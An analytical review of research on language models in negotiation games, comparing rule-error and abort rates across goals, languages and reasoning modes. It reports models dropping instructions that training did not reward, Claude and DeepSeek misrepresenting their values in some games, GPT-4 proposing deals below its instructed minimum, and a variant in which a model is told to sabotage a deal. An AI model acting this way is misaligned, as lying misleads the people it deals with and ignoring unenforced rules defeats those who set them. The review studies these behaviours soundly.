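Two inverted proposals still add up to the pool. In the earlier example, A gets one hat and both balls, and B gets the rest. The possible combinations for that deal score as follows.

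| What the players submit | Cooperative score | Semi-competitive scores | Strictly competitive scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both submit their own share | 16 each | A 9, B 7 | A 2, B −2 |
| Both submit the partner's share | 4 each | A 1, B 3 | A −2, B 2 |
| One submits their own share, the other the partner's | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

Two copies of a model can therefore succeed with either habit, as long as they share it. When the trained model met a person who entered their own share, both players claimed the same items and the deal failed. (The exception is a perfectly even split, where both shares are identical and it makes no difference whose share a player enters.)

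Liao and colleagues attribute the inverted proposals to the small number of successful games. When few games pass the filter, an odd strategy that happened to work in some of them can make up a large part of the training data. The scores in the table suggest another reason the inverted proposals persisted. In the cooperative and semi-competitive games, they give items to the players who value them less, so they might pass the first filter, when almost any deal is above average, but would fail once the average had risen. In the strictly competitive game, the average never rises, and inverting the proposals only changes which player wins, so the winner's record passes the filter either way.

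An inverted proposal is a convention, in the sense that the philosopher David Lewis gave the word in 1969. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) summarizes his definition as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with more than one possible solution. Driving on the left is a familiar example: it works because everyone else does it, and driving on the right would work just as well. (The fit isn't perfect here, since a player who is about to lose would prefer the proposals not to match. The filter kept the habit going by discarding the losers' records.)

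The rule requires each player to enter its own share, whoever the partner is. A model that had learned the rule would have done so against GPT-4 and people too. Neither self-play nor a count of rule errors could show whether the model had learned it.

Researchers who train game-playing agents had run into this problem before. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe how self-play can produce specialized conventions that fail with new partners. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that agents in a cooking game signalled to each other by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. A common test is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

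Both of those examples come from cooperative games, where theory predicts the problem. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) explains that it should not matter in two-player games of pure conflict, because all optimal strategies do equally well against an optimal opponent. But GPT-3.5's strategy was far from optimal. In strictly competitive Deal or No Deal, a player can guarantee not losing by claiming the whole pool. Either the proposals conflict and both players get zero, or the partner has claimed nothing and the player wins. Inverting proposals offers no such protection. A partner who knew of the habit could offer the model everything. The model would then submit an empty claim, and the partner would claim the whole pool and win by 10 points.

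The model reached deals with a copy of itself and entered the wrong player's items, which is evidence that it made a mistake. The 95% failure rate with people does not prove this by itself, because a competent player may also prefer no deal in this game.

The other two objectives produced milder signs of specialization. The cooperative model's average score with people peaked at 11.6 and fell to 8.7 by the tenth round. Among the models that started from GPT-4's semi-competitive games, the score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6 between the second and third rounds of self-play, while the score against a copy fell only from 5.8 to 5.6. Adapting increasingly to a copy's habits would produce this pattern. Longer messages could explain the decline in the cooperative game, but probably not the one in the semi-competitive game if conversations got shorter there too.

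Training against a fixed partner doesn't fully solve the problem either. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, used reinforcement learning to train models as sellers negotiating contracts with several terms, then tested them with two buyers not used in training. The smallest seller, trained at the highest learning rate, improved overall. But most of its gain came against the buyer from the same model family as the training buyers, which an average over both buyers would not have shown.

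### When following the rules also pays

The results under the cooperative and semi-competitive objectives can't show whether GPT-3.5 learned the rules or only what scores points. A player needs valid outputs to score, so either kind of learning would stop the errors. The inverted proposals are better evidence because the model could score without following the instructions. They required each player to enter its own share, but entering the partner's share worked just as well when copies of the model played each other, and training did not preserve the instructed behavior.

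The semi-competitive prompt contains another instruction that the program hardly enforces. It tells players to exchange a few messages before proposing, but the program rejects a proposal only if no message has been sent. Conversations in that game became shorter during training. If the trained model often proposed after one or two messages, it had learned to ignore a rule it could break without penalty. Counting the messages before each proposal in the saved games would show whether this happened.

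Tabacof and Joglekar saw something similar in their sellers, which were prompted to open the negotiation conversationally. Before training, the models named specific contract terms in their first turn in 0.4% to 26.0% of games, depending on the model. After training at a raised learning rate, the two largest did so in 76.6% and 99.7% of games, and named more than six terms on average. Naming terms does not clearly breach the instruction, and the researchers could not tell whether it caused the sellers' better results. But these openings were very favourable to the seller, and nothing in the reward discouraged them.

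Tabacof and Joglekar's reward also suggests a way to study rules and payoffs separately. A seller earns between 0 and 1 for a deal, depending on its terms, and loses 0.3 if there is no deal. A separate penalty for malformed turns is 0.05 times the share of the seller's turns that the program could not read, so one bad turn in ten lowers the reward by 0.005. In Deal or No Deal, four consecutive errors carry no direct penalty, but the fifth forfeits the entire game. With a separate penalty, researchers could change the penalty for rule-breaking without changing what a deal is worth. Tabacof and Joglekar kept theirs fixed, so they did not measure how it affects errors.

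### Testing a model under the other objective

A more direct test would train GPT-3.5 under one objective and count its errors under the other. Liao and colleagues tested each trained model only under the objective it had trained on, so two cells of this table are empty.

| Games with rule errors | Semi-competitive test | Cooperative test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 14% | 56% |
| Semi-competitive training | under 1% | not measured |
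| Cooperative training | not measured | under 1% |

The most useful missing number is the cooperative error rate of the model trained on semi-competitive games, because the untrained model made so many errors in cooperative games. If the rate stayed under 1%, the model would have learned to produce valid outputs whatever its goal. If it rose towards 56%, the training would have taught it habits tied to the semi-competitive game's prompt or shorter conversations. The result should also list errors by type, since a model that has learned where to put its tags may still send a message when only a proposal is allowed.

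Even a low error rate would leave some doubt about whether a model follows the written rules. The format is the same in both games, so a model that always lists books, hats and balls in that order would pass without using them. Changing an arbitrary rule, for instance by asking for balls first, would show whether the model adapts at once or keeps listing books first out of habit.

Experiments with whole games held back from training give some idea of what to expect. Horst and colleagues trained a model on seven dialogue games and tested it on new rounds of those games and on unfamiliar games. Imitation improved its results in the familiar games but harmed other skills, while reinforcement learning gave more balanced gains. In the official evaluation of Huq and Madhyastha's model, the clemscore rose by 32.85 points on held-out tests similar to its training but by only 6.53 on less similar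 ones. The clemscore alone doesn't show how much of that difference came from broken rules. Switching from the semi-competitive to the cooperative objective is a much smaller change than switching to a new game, so valid play would probably carry over better.

Running the test today would require a model that still often breaks the rules before training, or there would be no errors to remove. The small Qwen model, which initially completed fewer than a third of its games, might be a reasonable choice.

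## Newer models in 2025: similar abort rates in both games

Newer models broke the rules about as often in the cooperative game as in the semi-competitive one when given Hakimov and colleagues' two prompts, which differ only in the sentence stating the goal. They broke the rules slightly more often in the semi-competitive game, the opposite of the 2024 result, where GPT-3.5 made errors in 14% of semi-competitive games and 56% of cooperative ones.

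The study mainly tested whether models negotiate better when they reason, which here means writing out their working before each reply. It compared 14 configurations. Five models were tested both with and without reasoning: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. Llama-3.3-70B has no reasoning mode, so the researchers paired it with a "distilled" version that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek's R1 model. They tested GPT-OSS-120B only with reasoning and DeepSeek-V3.1 only without.

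Each configuration played 20 games per goal in English, German and Italian, always against a copy of itself. The games differed only in the language of their prompts. Hakimov and colleagues released the results in October 2025 and published them in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

### Abort rates by goal and language

The detailed results behind the published average of 8% work out to slightly different figures for the two goals.

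| Aborted games | Semi-competitive | Cooperative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 21 of 280 (7.5%) | 11 of 280 (3.9%) |
| German | 35 of 280 (12.5%) | 37 of 280 (13.2%) |
| Italian | 20 of 280 (7.1%) | 16 of 280 (5.7%) |
| All | 76 of 840 (9.0%) | 64 of 840 (7.6%) |

(These counts come from rounded percentages and could be off by a game or two. A separate breakdown of the English games lists 22 and 10 aborts.)

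The overall difference of 1.4 points is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The data are roughly compatible with a cooperative rate anywhere from 4 points lower to 1 point higher than the semi-competitive one, but not with a gap close to the 42 points of 2024.

In English, the abort rate in the cooperative game was about half that in the semi-competitive game. This difference would be 1.8 standard errors if every game were independent, which is suggestive at best. The real uncertainty is larger because games played by the same model tend to fail in the same way.

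Averages could also hide opposite changes in individual models, so the next table gives the number of aborted games for each configuration, out of about 60 per goal.

| Model | With reasoning: semi-competitive | With reasoning: cooperative | Without reasoning: semi-competitive | Without reasoning: cooperative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
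| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-70B (distilled / original) | 15 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Nemotron Nano | 28 | 28 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | – | – | 1 | 0 |

No configuration resembles GPT-3.5, which had four cooperative aborts for every semi-competitive one. Qwen3 with reasoning had the largest excess in the cooperative game, at three games in 60. Claude and the reasoning versions of GPT-5 never broke a rule, so the configurations with many errors are more informative. GPT-5 without reasoning had 4 semi-competitive aborts and 5 cooperative ones, whereas GPT-3.5's ratio would have predicted about 16 cooperative ones.

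### The two Llama models in English

The English difference comes mostly from the two Llama models, which had 13 of the 22 semi-competitive aborts and 4 of the 10 cooperative ones. The other twelve configurations together had 9 semi-competitive and 6 cooperative aborts in about 240 games per goal.

All of the Llama aborts were syntax errors. The original Llama-3.3-70B lost 9 of its 20 semi-competitive games this way in English, but only 1 in German and 2 in Italian. The items and values were the same, so translating the prompt into German was enough to bring the abort rate down from 45% to 5%. (The cooperative game shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with 4 aborts in English and none in German.)

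That 40-point drop had nothing to do with the goal, yet it is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-3.5's two error rates. This doesn't prove that wording caused the 2024 gap, but it makes it risky to attribute a gap of that size to the goal when the prompts also differ in other ways.

### Nemotron's German proposals

German had about twice as many aborts as the other languages because one configuration, Nemotron with reasoning, completed none of its 40 German games. Under the German prompt, a proposal must be in square brackets and begin with "Vorschlag", but Hakimov and colleagues read some of the transcripts and found that Nemotron always wrote its proposal in English. It also tended to propose before sending any message, so the games ended with the first output.

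These 40 games make up more than a quarter of all aborts in the study. Without them, the overall rates would be 6.8% in the semi-competitive game and 5.4% in the cooperative one.

The researchers suspect that Nemotron wrote in English because it reasoned in English. It completed all 40 German games without reasoning, which supports this. But English reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The study's open-weight models, which anyone can download, nearly all reasoned in English during German games, with only 6% of their reasoning in German. Qwen3 with reasoning and GPT-OSS switched back to German for their replies. Qwen3 completed all but one of its 40 German games, and GPT-OSS completed all but two.

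This kind of rule error is weak evidence of whether a model understood the game. Nemotron may well have known what a proposal was and when it could make one. A single re-prompt might have fixed the keyword, but the model's English games suggest it would then have failed for another reason.

### Most failed games broke no rule

In the English games, rule errors caused only a small share of the failures.

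| Outcome of English games | Semi-competitive | Cooperative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deal | 136 | 151 |
| No deal after a wrong proposal | 61 | 52 |
| No deal after a premature proposal | 60 | 63 |
| Aborted: wrong syntax | 20 | 8 |
| Aborted: impossible proposal | 2 | 2 |

(The published counts add up to 279 and 276 games rather than 280.)

Aborts make up 15% of the semi-competitive failures and 8% of the cooperative ones. Impossible proposals, the most blatant kind of rule-breaking, ended only four games, all played by Nemotron. In nearly all the other failed games, both players followed the format but submitted incompatible proposals.

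About half of those failures followed a proposal that departed from the agreed division. Without reasoning, GPT-5 failed this way in 12 semi-competitive games and 11 cooperative ones, and GPT-5 mini did so in 8 and 13. The model sometimes entered its partner's share, sometimes the whole pool, and sometimes a list unrelated to the conversation. The trained GPT-3.5 of 2024 also entered its partner's share, but consistently enough that two copies could still reach a deal. GPT-5 seems to have made the mistake irregularly, so the proposals usually clashed.

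The other half followed a premature proposal, made before the two players had discussed and agreed on a division. Nemotron, with and without reasoning, accounted for 32 of the 60 semi-competitive cases and 33 of the 63 cooperative ones. Its reasoning often correctly included the fact that the other player's values were unknown, but never seemed to include the option of asking about them.

A stranger example comes from Qwen3 in a cooperative game played in Italian. The pool held a potato, a glove, two rulers, a whistle and two cards. Player A listed its own values and asked for player B's. B valued only the potato (7 points) and the whistle (3 points). In several hundred lines of reasoning, B noted that a bad proposal would leave both players with nothing, but it also came to treat A's values as its own. It then decided to propose at once, partly to save messages, and claimed the glove, both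 rulers and both cards, all worthless to it. A had received no answer and had to guess, so it made a modest, sensible claim of one ruler and one card. Together they had claimed three rulers and three cards, more than the pool held, so both players got zero in a game where the best division was worth 19 points.

A premature proposal can still lead to a deal if the other player happens to claim few enough items. This happened in 16 cooperative games and 6 semi-competitive ones, and the result was worse than the players could have reached by talking.

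Overall, neither kind of failure depended much on the goal, though some models' results differed between the games. GPT-5 mini with reasoning had 6 failures from wrong proposals in the semi-competitive game and none in the cooperative one, and GPT-OSS had 7 and 1. Hakimov and colleagues say the reason is unclear. With 14 configurations and 20 games in each cell, one difference this large would not be surprising, though two are a little harder to attribute to chance. If anything, these models had more trouble in the semi-competitive game, again the opposite of GPT-3.5's pattern.

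### What reasoning changed

Reasoning had a much larger effect than the goal. In the English semi-competitive game, GPT-5 reached agreement in 95% of games with reasoning and 28% without it. No game aborted in either case, so the abort rate does not reflect this difference.

Six models or model pairs played both with and without reasoning. Across their English games under both goals (about 240 in each column), reasoning reduced one type of failure far more than the others.

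| English games, both goals | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No deal after a wrong proposal | 70 | 22 |
| No deal after a premature proposal | 56 | 58 |
| Aborted | 18 | 11 |

Wrong proposals fell by more than two-thirds, mainly because GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini made far fewer of them. A written intermediate step probably helps a model enter the right share, since it has to look back at the conversation and work out which items belong to it. But even with reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4 reached agreement in 85% of the English semi-competitive games and all of the cooperative ones.

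The total number of failures from premature proposals was nearly the same with and without reasoning, but the effect differed between models. With reasoning, these failures fell from 14 to 6 for Qwen3 and rose from 1 to 19 for the Llama pair. A model can reason at length and still act on a misunderstanding of how the game works.

Across all three languages, aborts were less frequent with reasoning in only three of the six pairs, although the paper concludes that most models follow instructions more consistently with it. GPT-5 went from 9 aborts to none, GPT-5 mini from 12 to none, and Qwen3 from 8 to 3. Claude had none either way. Nemotron went from 3 aborts to 56, and the distilled Llama had 25 where the original had 18. In total, the six pairs had 50 aborts without reasoning and 84 with it. Nemotron's German games account for 40 of the 84.

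Hakimov and colleagues saw the same split in Clean Up, the tile-moving game with penalties for invalid moves. Open-weight models with reasoning had the largest share of aborted games. In some of these games, the players had arranged the tiles well but then used up their penalties. The researchers suggest that reasoning may add noise that leads these models to incur more penalties.

The models' reasoning shows some signs of what went wrong. The team had GPT-5 label the reasoning in 309 transcripts from the study's three games and looked for loops, where a model repeats the same thought or action at least three times. About 54% of Nemotron's reasoning passages contained a loop, as did 34% of the distilled Llama's and 0.2% of Claude's. But Qwen3 looped in 60% of its passages and still played well, so loops alone don't ruin a game. The distilled Llama also had trouble staying in one language,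 and in one German game it switched among eight languages in a single reasoning passage.

On average across all three games and languages, reasoning raised GPT-5's clemscore by 31.4 points and made the model nearly four times as expensive to run.

### What changed with the goal

The way most of the models shared information shows that they did not ignore the sentence about the goal, so this cannot explain their similar abort rates. Telling the partner exact item values helps both players in the cooperative game, but may give the partner an advantage in the semi-competitive game.

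| English games in which the model told its exact values | Cooperative | Semi-competitive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 19 of 19 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 19 of 20 | 4 of 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | 17 of 19 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5 mini, without reasoning | 12 of 19 | 9 of 20 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
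| GPT-OSS, with reasoning | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 13 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Across all 14 configurations, models disclosed exact values in 47% of cooperative games and 15% of semi-competitive ones. The sentence that caused this difference left the abort rate almost unchanged. GPT-5 with reasoning changed its behaviour completely between the two games and broke no rules in either.

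Claude told its partner which items it preferred but almost never their exact values, even in the cooperative game, where secrecy can't help. It sometimes said that it did not want to reveal them. This did little harm, since its cooperative deals in English were among the best in the study. Nemotron usually made proposals without talking, so how much it disclosed could not depend on whether the game was cooperative or competitive.

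The goal changed what models talked about as well. In 35 cooperative games, players reached the best possible result after explicitly discussing how to maximize the total, compared with 2 such games in the semi-competitive version. (The paper's text credits this habit to the GPT-5 models without reasoning, but its own counts show it mostly in the versions with reasoning.)

Lying was uncommon under either goal. Claude without reasoning misrepresented its preferences in 5 semi-competitive games and 1 cooperative game, as self-interest would predict. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 6 semi-competitive games and 9 cooperative games. In the cooperative game, it often stated precise but completely wrong values at first and corrected them later, which looks more like confusion than strategy.

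The goal also affected how often players left items unclaimed, sometimes deliberately. Unclaimed items were the main reason for lost points in 16 semi-competitive deals but only 3 cooperative ones. All of these deals would have been void under the 2024 rules.

### Why the 2024 gap did not reappear

The two studies differ in at least six ways that could affect how often a game contains an error.

| | Liao and colleagues, 2024 | Hakimov and colleagues, 2025 |
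| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | GPT-3.5 | 14 newer configurations |
| Prompts for the two goals | Written separately | Identical except for one sentence |
| Ordinary messages | Must begin with a tag | Free text without square brackets |
| Message and proposal in one output | Error | Accepted |
| Proposal before any message | Error | Allowed |
| After an error | Up to four more attempts | Game aborted |

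Re-prompting can't explain the missing gap, because the 14% and 56% count every game with at least one error, whether or not GPT-3.5 recovered.

The different treatment of early proposals doesn't explain it either. The players exchanged no messages in 58 of the English semi-competitive games and 55 of the cooperative ones, and Liao and colleagues' program would have counted an error in each. Some of these games also aborted, but the exact overlap is uncertain, so adding them would bring the English error rate to between 21% and 27% in the semi-competitive game and between 20% and 23% in the cooperative one. These rates are much higher than the original ones but still show no excess in the cooperative game. Nemotron alone accounts for 40 of the silent games under each goal.

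Conversation length could not have created a gap in abort rates in the 2025 study, since English games averaged 4.6 outputs under the semi-competitive goal and 4.5 under the cooperative one, including the proposals. Length also mattered less because ordinary messages needed no tag, so almost all the risk of a format error lay in the two proposals at the end. In the 2024 game, a player could make a format error in every output.

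Better models partly explain the similar abort rates, at least for Claude and for GPT-5 with reasoning, which made no errors in either game. But several weaker configurations still made many errors without making more of them in the cooperative game, so general weakness is not enough to produce the 2024 pattern. The newer results can't rule out that something peculiar to GPT-3.5 produced it.

The two remaining differences, the separately written prompts and the ban on combining a message with a proposal, are the most plausible causes. An example from Hakimov and colleagues shows why the ban could matter. In a cooperative game in English, two copies of GPT-5 with reasoning shared their exact values and found the best division of a phone, two mirrors and two fruits. In a single output, player A then agreed to the split, called it "great" and added its proposal in brackets. The program extracted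 the proposal, the partner submitted a matching one, and the pair earned the maximum of 14 points. Under the 2024 rules, player A's output would have been an error of a kind typical of GPT-3.5.

The cooperative goal may therefore also make newer models more likely to add a friendly sentence to their proposals, which the 2025 program would not count. Someone could check this by counting the proposals with a conversational sentence under each goal in the existing transcripts. If there were many more in the cooperative games, the 2024 rules would have produced a gap in abort rates for the newer models as well. If the numbers were similar, the wording of the 2024 prompts or a quirk of GPT-3.5 would be the better explanation.

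### Models of 2026

Newer results don't separate the two goals. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald et al., 2026) tested nine models on 14 dialogue games in 30 languages. Each model played ten games of Deal or No Deal per language. For individual games, the paper reports only the clemscore, not the share of completed games.

A high score still limits how many games a model can have aborted. A model that aborts one game in ten can't score more than 90, even if it plays the other nine perfectly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored above 90 in 27 of the 30 languages and between 88 and 90 in Lithuanian, Russian and Serbian. It therefore aborted at most 3 of its 300 games, or 1%.

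| Model | Deal or No Deal clemscore, English |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 80 |
| GLM-5.2 | 60 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 48 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 47 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 4 |

Lower scores are harder to interpret because a score of 80 could mean two aborted games and eight perfect ones, or ten completed games with some poor or failed deals. Ten games is a small sample, and the researchers ran each language only once, so small differences between models mean little.

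The language problem that stopped Nemotron in 2025 may persist. Google's Gemma-4-26B, which had a perfect score in English, scored 0 in Irish, as did DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The game was playable in Irish, since GPT-5.4 scored 100 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90 with the same prompts. Repeatedly writing the wrong keyword would explain a fall from 100 to 0, but so would making conflicting proposals. Hakimov and colleagues attribute a few near-zero completion rates to the rules their program uses to read answers rather than to the models.

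A new comparison of the two goals would need models that break the rules more often than GPT-5.4. Across all 14 games, Mistral Large 3 completed about 80% of its English runs and Apertus-1.5-8B about 53%, so either would make enough errors to count.

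## Games with several issues or several parties

Two earlier studies varied the conflict between players in other games. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, changed what the players had to agree on, so that their interests sometimes clashed and sometimes coincided. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, had six parties negotiate and told one of them to be greedy or to sabotage the deal. Both studies tested models of the GPT-4 generation or older, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. Two teams have since rerun the six-party study with newer models.

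### Opposed and shared interests

Davidson and colleagues explain their game with a pizza. If Alice and Bob are both hungry, the number of slices each gets is a distributive issue, because every slice Alice gains, Bob loses. If both like cheese, the amount of cheese is a compatible issue, because the same choice is best for both. If Bob loves a thick crust and Alice only slightly prefers a thin one, he can give her some slices in return for the crust, and both are better off. The paper calls games that allow such trades integrative.

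In the experiments, the players were advisers to a landlord and a tenant. The rent ranged from $500 to $1,500, and each extra $100 gave the landlord one more point and the tenant one fewer. Lease length was a compatible issue, since both sides earned 0 points for six months and 10 for three years. Both sides scored zero unless they settled every issue within ten rounds.

Even in "cooperative" bargaining, every player pursues its own score rather than a joint one, and only the payoff tables differ. Each player sees only its own table, so the landlord's instructions look the same whether the tenant wants a long lease or a short one. A model could respond to the type of issue only after the conversation had revealed it.

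### Word limits, format and private notes

Before each message, the model wrote a private note. The prompt limited notes and messages to 64 words each and instructed the model to end every note with an acceptable offer on each issue, in JSON. Davidson and colleagues report how often models kept to the word limits and how often a simple program could read the offers in the notes.

They also check whether a model's offers contradict its notes, as when Alice writes that she would accept five slices and then asks for four. A wrong proposal in Deal or No Deal contradicts an agreement rather than the model's own note. The partner can't cause the contradiction here, because the model writes its message directly after the note. But the prompt only asks for "an acceptable offer", and a model that wrote down its target rather than its minimum could reasonably ask for less. GPT-3.5 also extracted the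 offers from the messages, so some of the contradictions may be extraction errors.

| Self-play, share of cases | Notes within limit | Messages within limit | Valid format | Offers consistent with notes | Soft agreement | Hard agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Google chat-bison | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
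| Cohere Command | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Cohere Command-light | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Claude 2 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

A soft agreement means that the two players' notes list the same acceptable offers. For a hard agreement, both must also write a fixed phrase saying that they agree on all issues.

These faults were breaches of instructions rather than rule errors, and none of them ended a game. The word limits existed only in the prompt, and when the program couldn't read a note, GPT-3.5 read it instead. Claude 2 could therefore agree most often while keeping only 9% of its messages within the limit. GPT-4 followed all three instructions perfectly but reached soft agreement in only 28% of games. Across the six models, those that kept to the message limit more often tended to agree less often (rank correlation −0.89), though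 six models is a very small sample.

GPT-4 mostly ran out of time, with games lasting an average of 9.6 of the ten rounds. In early trials, it quickly narrowed a disagreement over rent to between $900 and $1,000, then moved slowly towards the middle with offers such as $925 and $942. Showing GPT-4 which round it was in raised its agreement rate by almost 50%.

Those offers also seem to break a rule. The prompt listed seven negotiation rules, one of which forbade offers outside the payoff table, and the published table has no $942. Unless the early trials used a table with smaller increments, GPT-4's offers were impossible proposals under this game's rules. Davidson and colleagues don't report how often models did this, so GPT-4's three perfect scores cover length and format but not the negotiation rules.

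### Why cooperative bargaining seemed hardest

The paper concludes that cooperative bargaining games were the most challenging for the models. It reports results on word limits, format and contradictions only as averages over all games, so this conclusion concerns agreement and payoffs, not rule-breaking. The next table averages the six models' self-play results, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1.

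| Game | Soft agreement | Payoff when agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One distributive issue | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| One compatible issue | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Two distributive issues, same priorities | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| One of each, same priorities | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Two distributive issues, different priorities | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| One of each, different priorities | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Models agreed at least as often when the game had a compatible issue, but most did not take full advantage of it. With one compatible issue, the average agreement gave each player 0.82 out of a possible 1.00, and Claude 2's gave 0.61. GPT-4 earned 0.99 when it reached agreement. With two distributive issues and different priorities, a good trade would have given both players clearly more than 0.50, but models barely exceeded that. When failed games count as zero, models earned 46% of the available payoff on one compatible issue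 and 51% on one distributive issue, a small difference. Many of the individual rates also have standard errors of 0.10 or more.

Hard agreements indirectly measure instruction-following in each type of game, because the players' notes can match without both players writing the required phrase. When different models played each other, about 53% of soft agreements were also hard agreements in purely competitive games, compared with 46% to 51% in games with some room for cooperation, depending on how one weights the single-issue and two-issue games. The type of game made little difference to compliance with this one instruction.

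Davidson and colleagues suggest that strong models in these mixed pairings nudged weaker ones towards following instructions and performed worse themselves as a result, but the figures have a simpler explanation.

| Messages within limit | Self-play | Mixed pairs, as reported | Average of own and partners' self-play rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| chat-bison | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
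| GPT-3.5 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Command | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Claude 2 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

If each model's reported figure averages both players in its games, the last two columns should nearly match even if no model changed its behaviour. They match to within about 0.03. The paper doesn't say that it calculated the figures this way, but the match is close enough that the figures shouldn't count as evidence that partners influence compliance.

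Some later work tries to block invalid messages instead of only counting them. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that checks each message against the rules of a negotiation before the other agent receives it. In 30 trials per condition, two models reached agreement about 97% and 93% of the time in free conversation, and in every trial when they had to follow a fixed structure of offers and replies. The gap was much larger in a first analysis, before the researchers corrected for errors in how their software detected agreements. A third task, in which three parties had to divide resources, succeeded only 4.2% of the time, and the researchers report it as a failed experiment.

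### Six parties with private minimums

Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted their game from an exercise for teaching negotiation. In one version, a company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. It negotiates with the ministry that would pay for the project, an environmental group called the Green Alliance, a workers' union, the neighbouring cities and the local governor. They must settle five issues, such as the size of the grant and the location of the buildings, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for every option, up to a total of 100. Each is also instructed in its prompt not to accept a deal that scores below its minimum.

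The parties take turns for 24 rounds, supporting earlier deals or proposing new ones. Eventix then makes a final proposal, which passes if at least five parties reach their minimum scores, including Eventix and the ministry, which both have a veto. The parties never vote, because the program compares their scores with the minimums.

The researchers count a proposal as a "wrong deal" if it is worth less to the party proposing it than that party's own minimum. The program accepts such proposals, so they are not rule errors, but they do contradict an explicit instruction, like offers beyond a reservation value in price bargaining. The following rates come from games in which all six parties were told to compromise.

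| Model | Wrong deals | Games with a successful final deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 1.4% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 60% |
| Llama 2 70B | 11% | 76% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11% | 65% |
| Gemini Pro | 13% | 45% |
| Llama 2 13B | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19% | 20% |

Only the final proposal counts, so a model can propose many wrong deals along the way and still do well, as Llama 2 70B did. The negotiation fails if the final proposal is wrong. When GPT-3.5 played Eventix and GPT-4 played all the other parties, success fell to 50%, partly because GPT-3.5 often proposed deals below Eventix's minimum towards the end.

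Abdelnabi and colleagues treat wrong deals mainly as errors of calculation, and their transcripts show GPT-3.5 adding up scores incorrectly and misreading its own minimum. The number of parties seems to matter as well. With three parties, 11% of GPT-3.5's proposals and 3% of Mixtral's were wrong deals, compared with 19% and 11% with six. (Adding parties also changes whose proposals enter the average, and some minimums are harder to meet than others.)

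A party can fall below its minimum score by compromising. The Green Alliance, for example, needs 50 points and cares about only two issues. If it takes the middle option on both, allowing a few offshore buildings and accepting protection of the local wildlife rather than improvements to it, it gets 22 + 25 = 47 points. A model that doesn't add up the points can easily miss that the most natural compromise in the game is a wrong deal for this party.

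### What greed and sabotage changed

In the greedy variant, one or two parties are told to maximize their own scores while still aiming for a deal. In the sabotage variant, one party tries to prevent a deal, or to get as much as it can if a deal looks likely. The saboteur either chooses a party to isolate or is assigned one. The original study reports success rates and scores for these variants but no wrong-deal rates, so it can't show whether these incentives changed how often parties went below their minimums.

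One party's greed might push another into proposing a deal below its own minimum. In one greedy game, the other parties had settled on an onshore site and improvements to the environment, which suit the Green Alliance perfectly and are worth nothing to Eventix. GPT-4, playing Eventix, calculated that its planned final deal was worth 49 points, gave its minimum as 55, and proposed the deal anyway. Its reasoning then referred to a "minimum acceptable score of 49" and a possible total of 59. That total makes sense only with the 10-point bonus that Eventix gets if all six parties agree, so the proposal was partly a gamble that they would. In another greedy game, GPT-4 found that a deal was worth only 44 to Eventix and changed it until it was worth 55.

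The greedy party should make fewer wrong deals because it has a reason to ask for more. The environmental party's proposals did give it more points in GPT-4's greedy and sabotage games than when it was compromising. The rate of wrong deals across all six parties could therefore stay the same even if the greedy party made fewer and the others made more.

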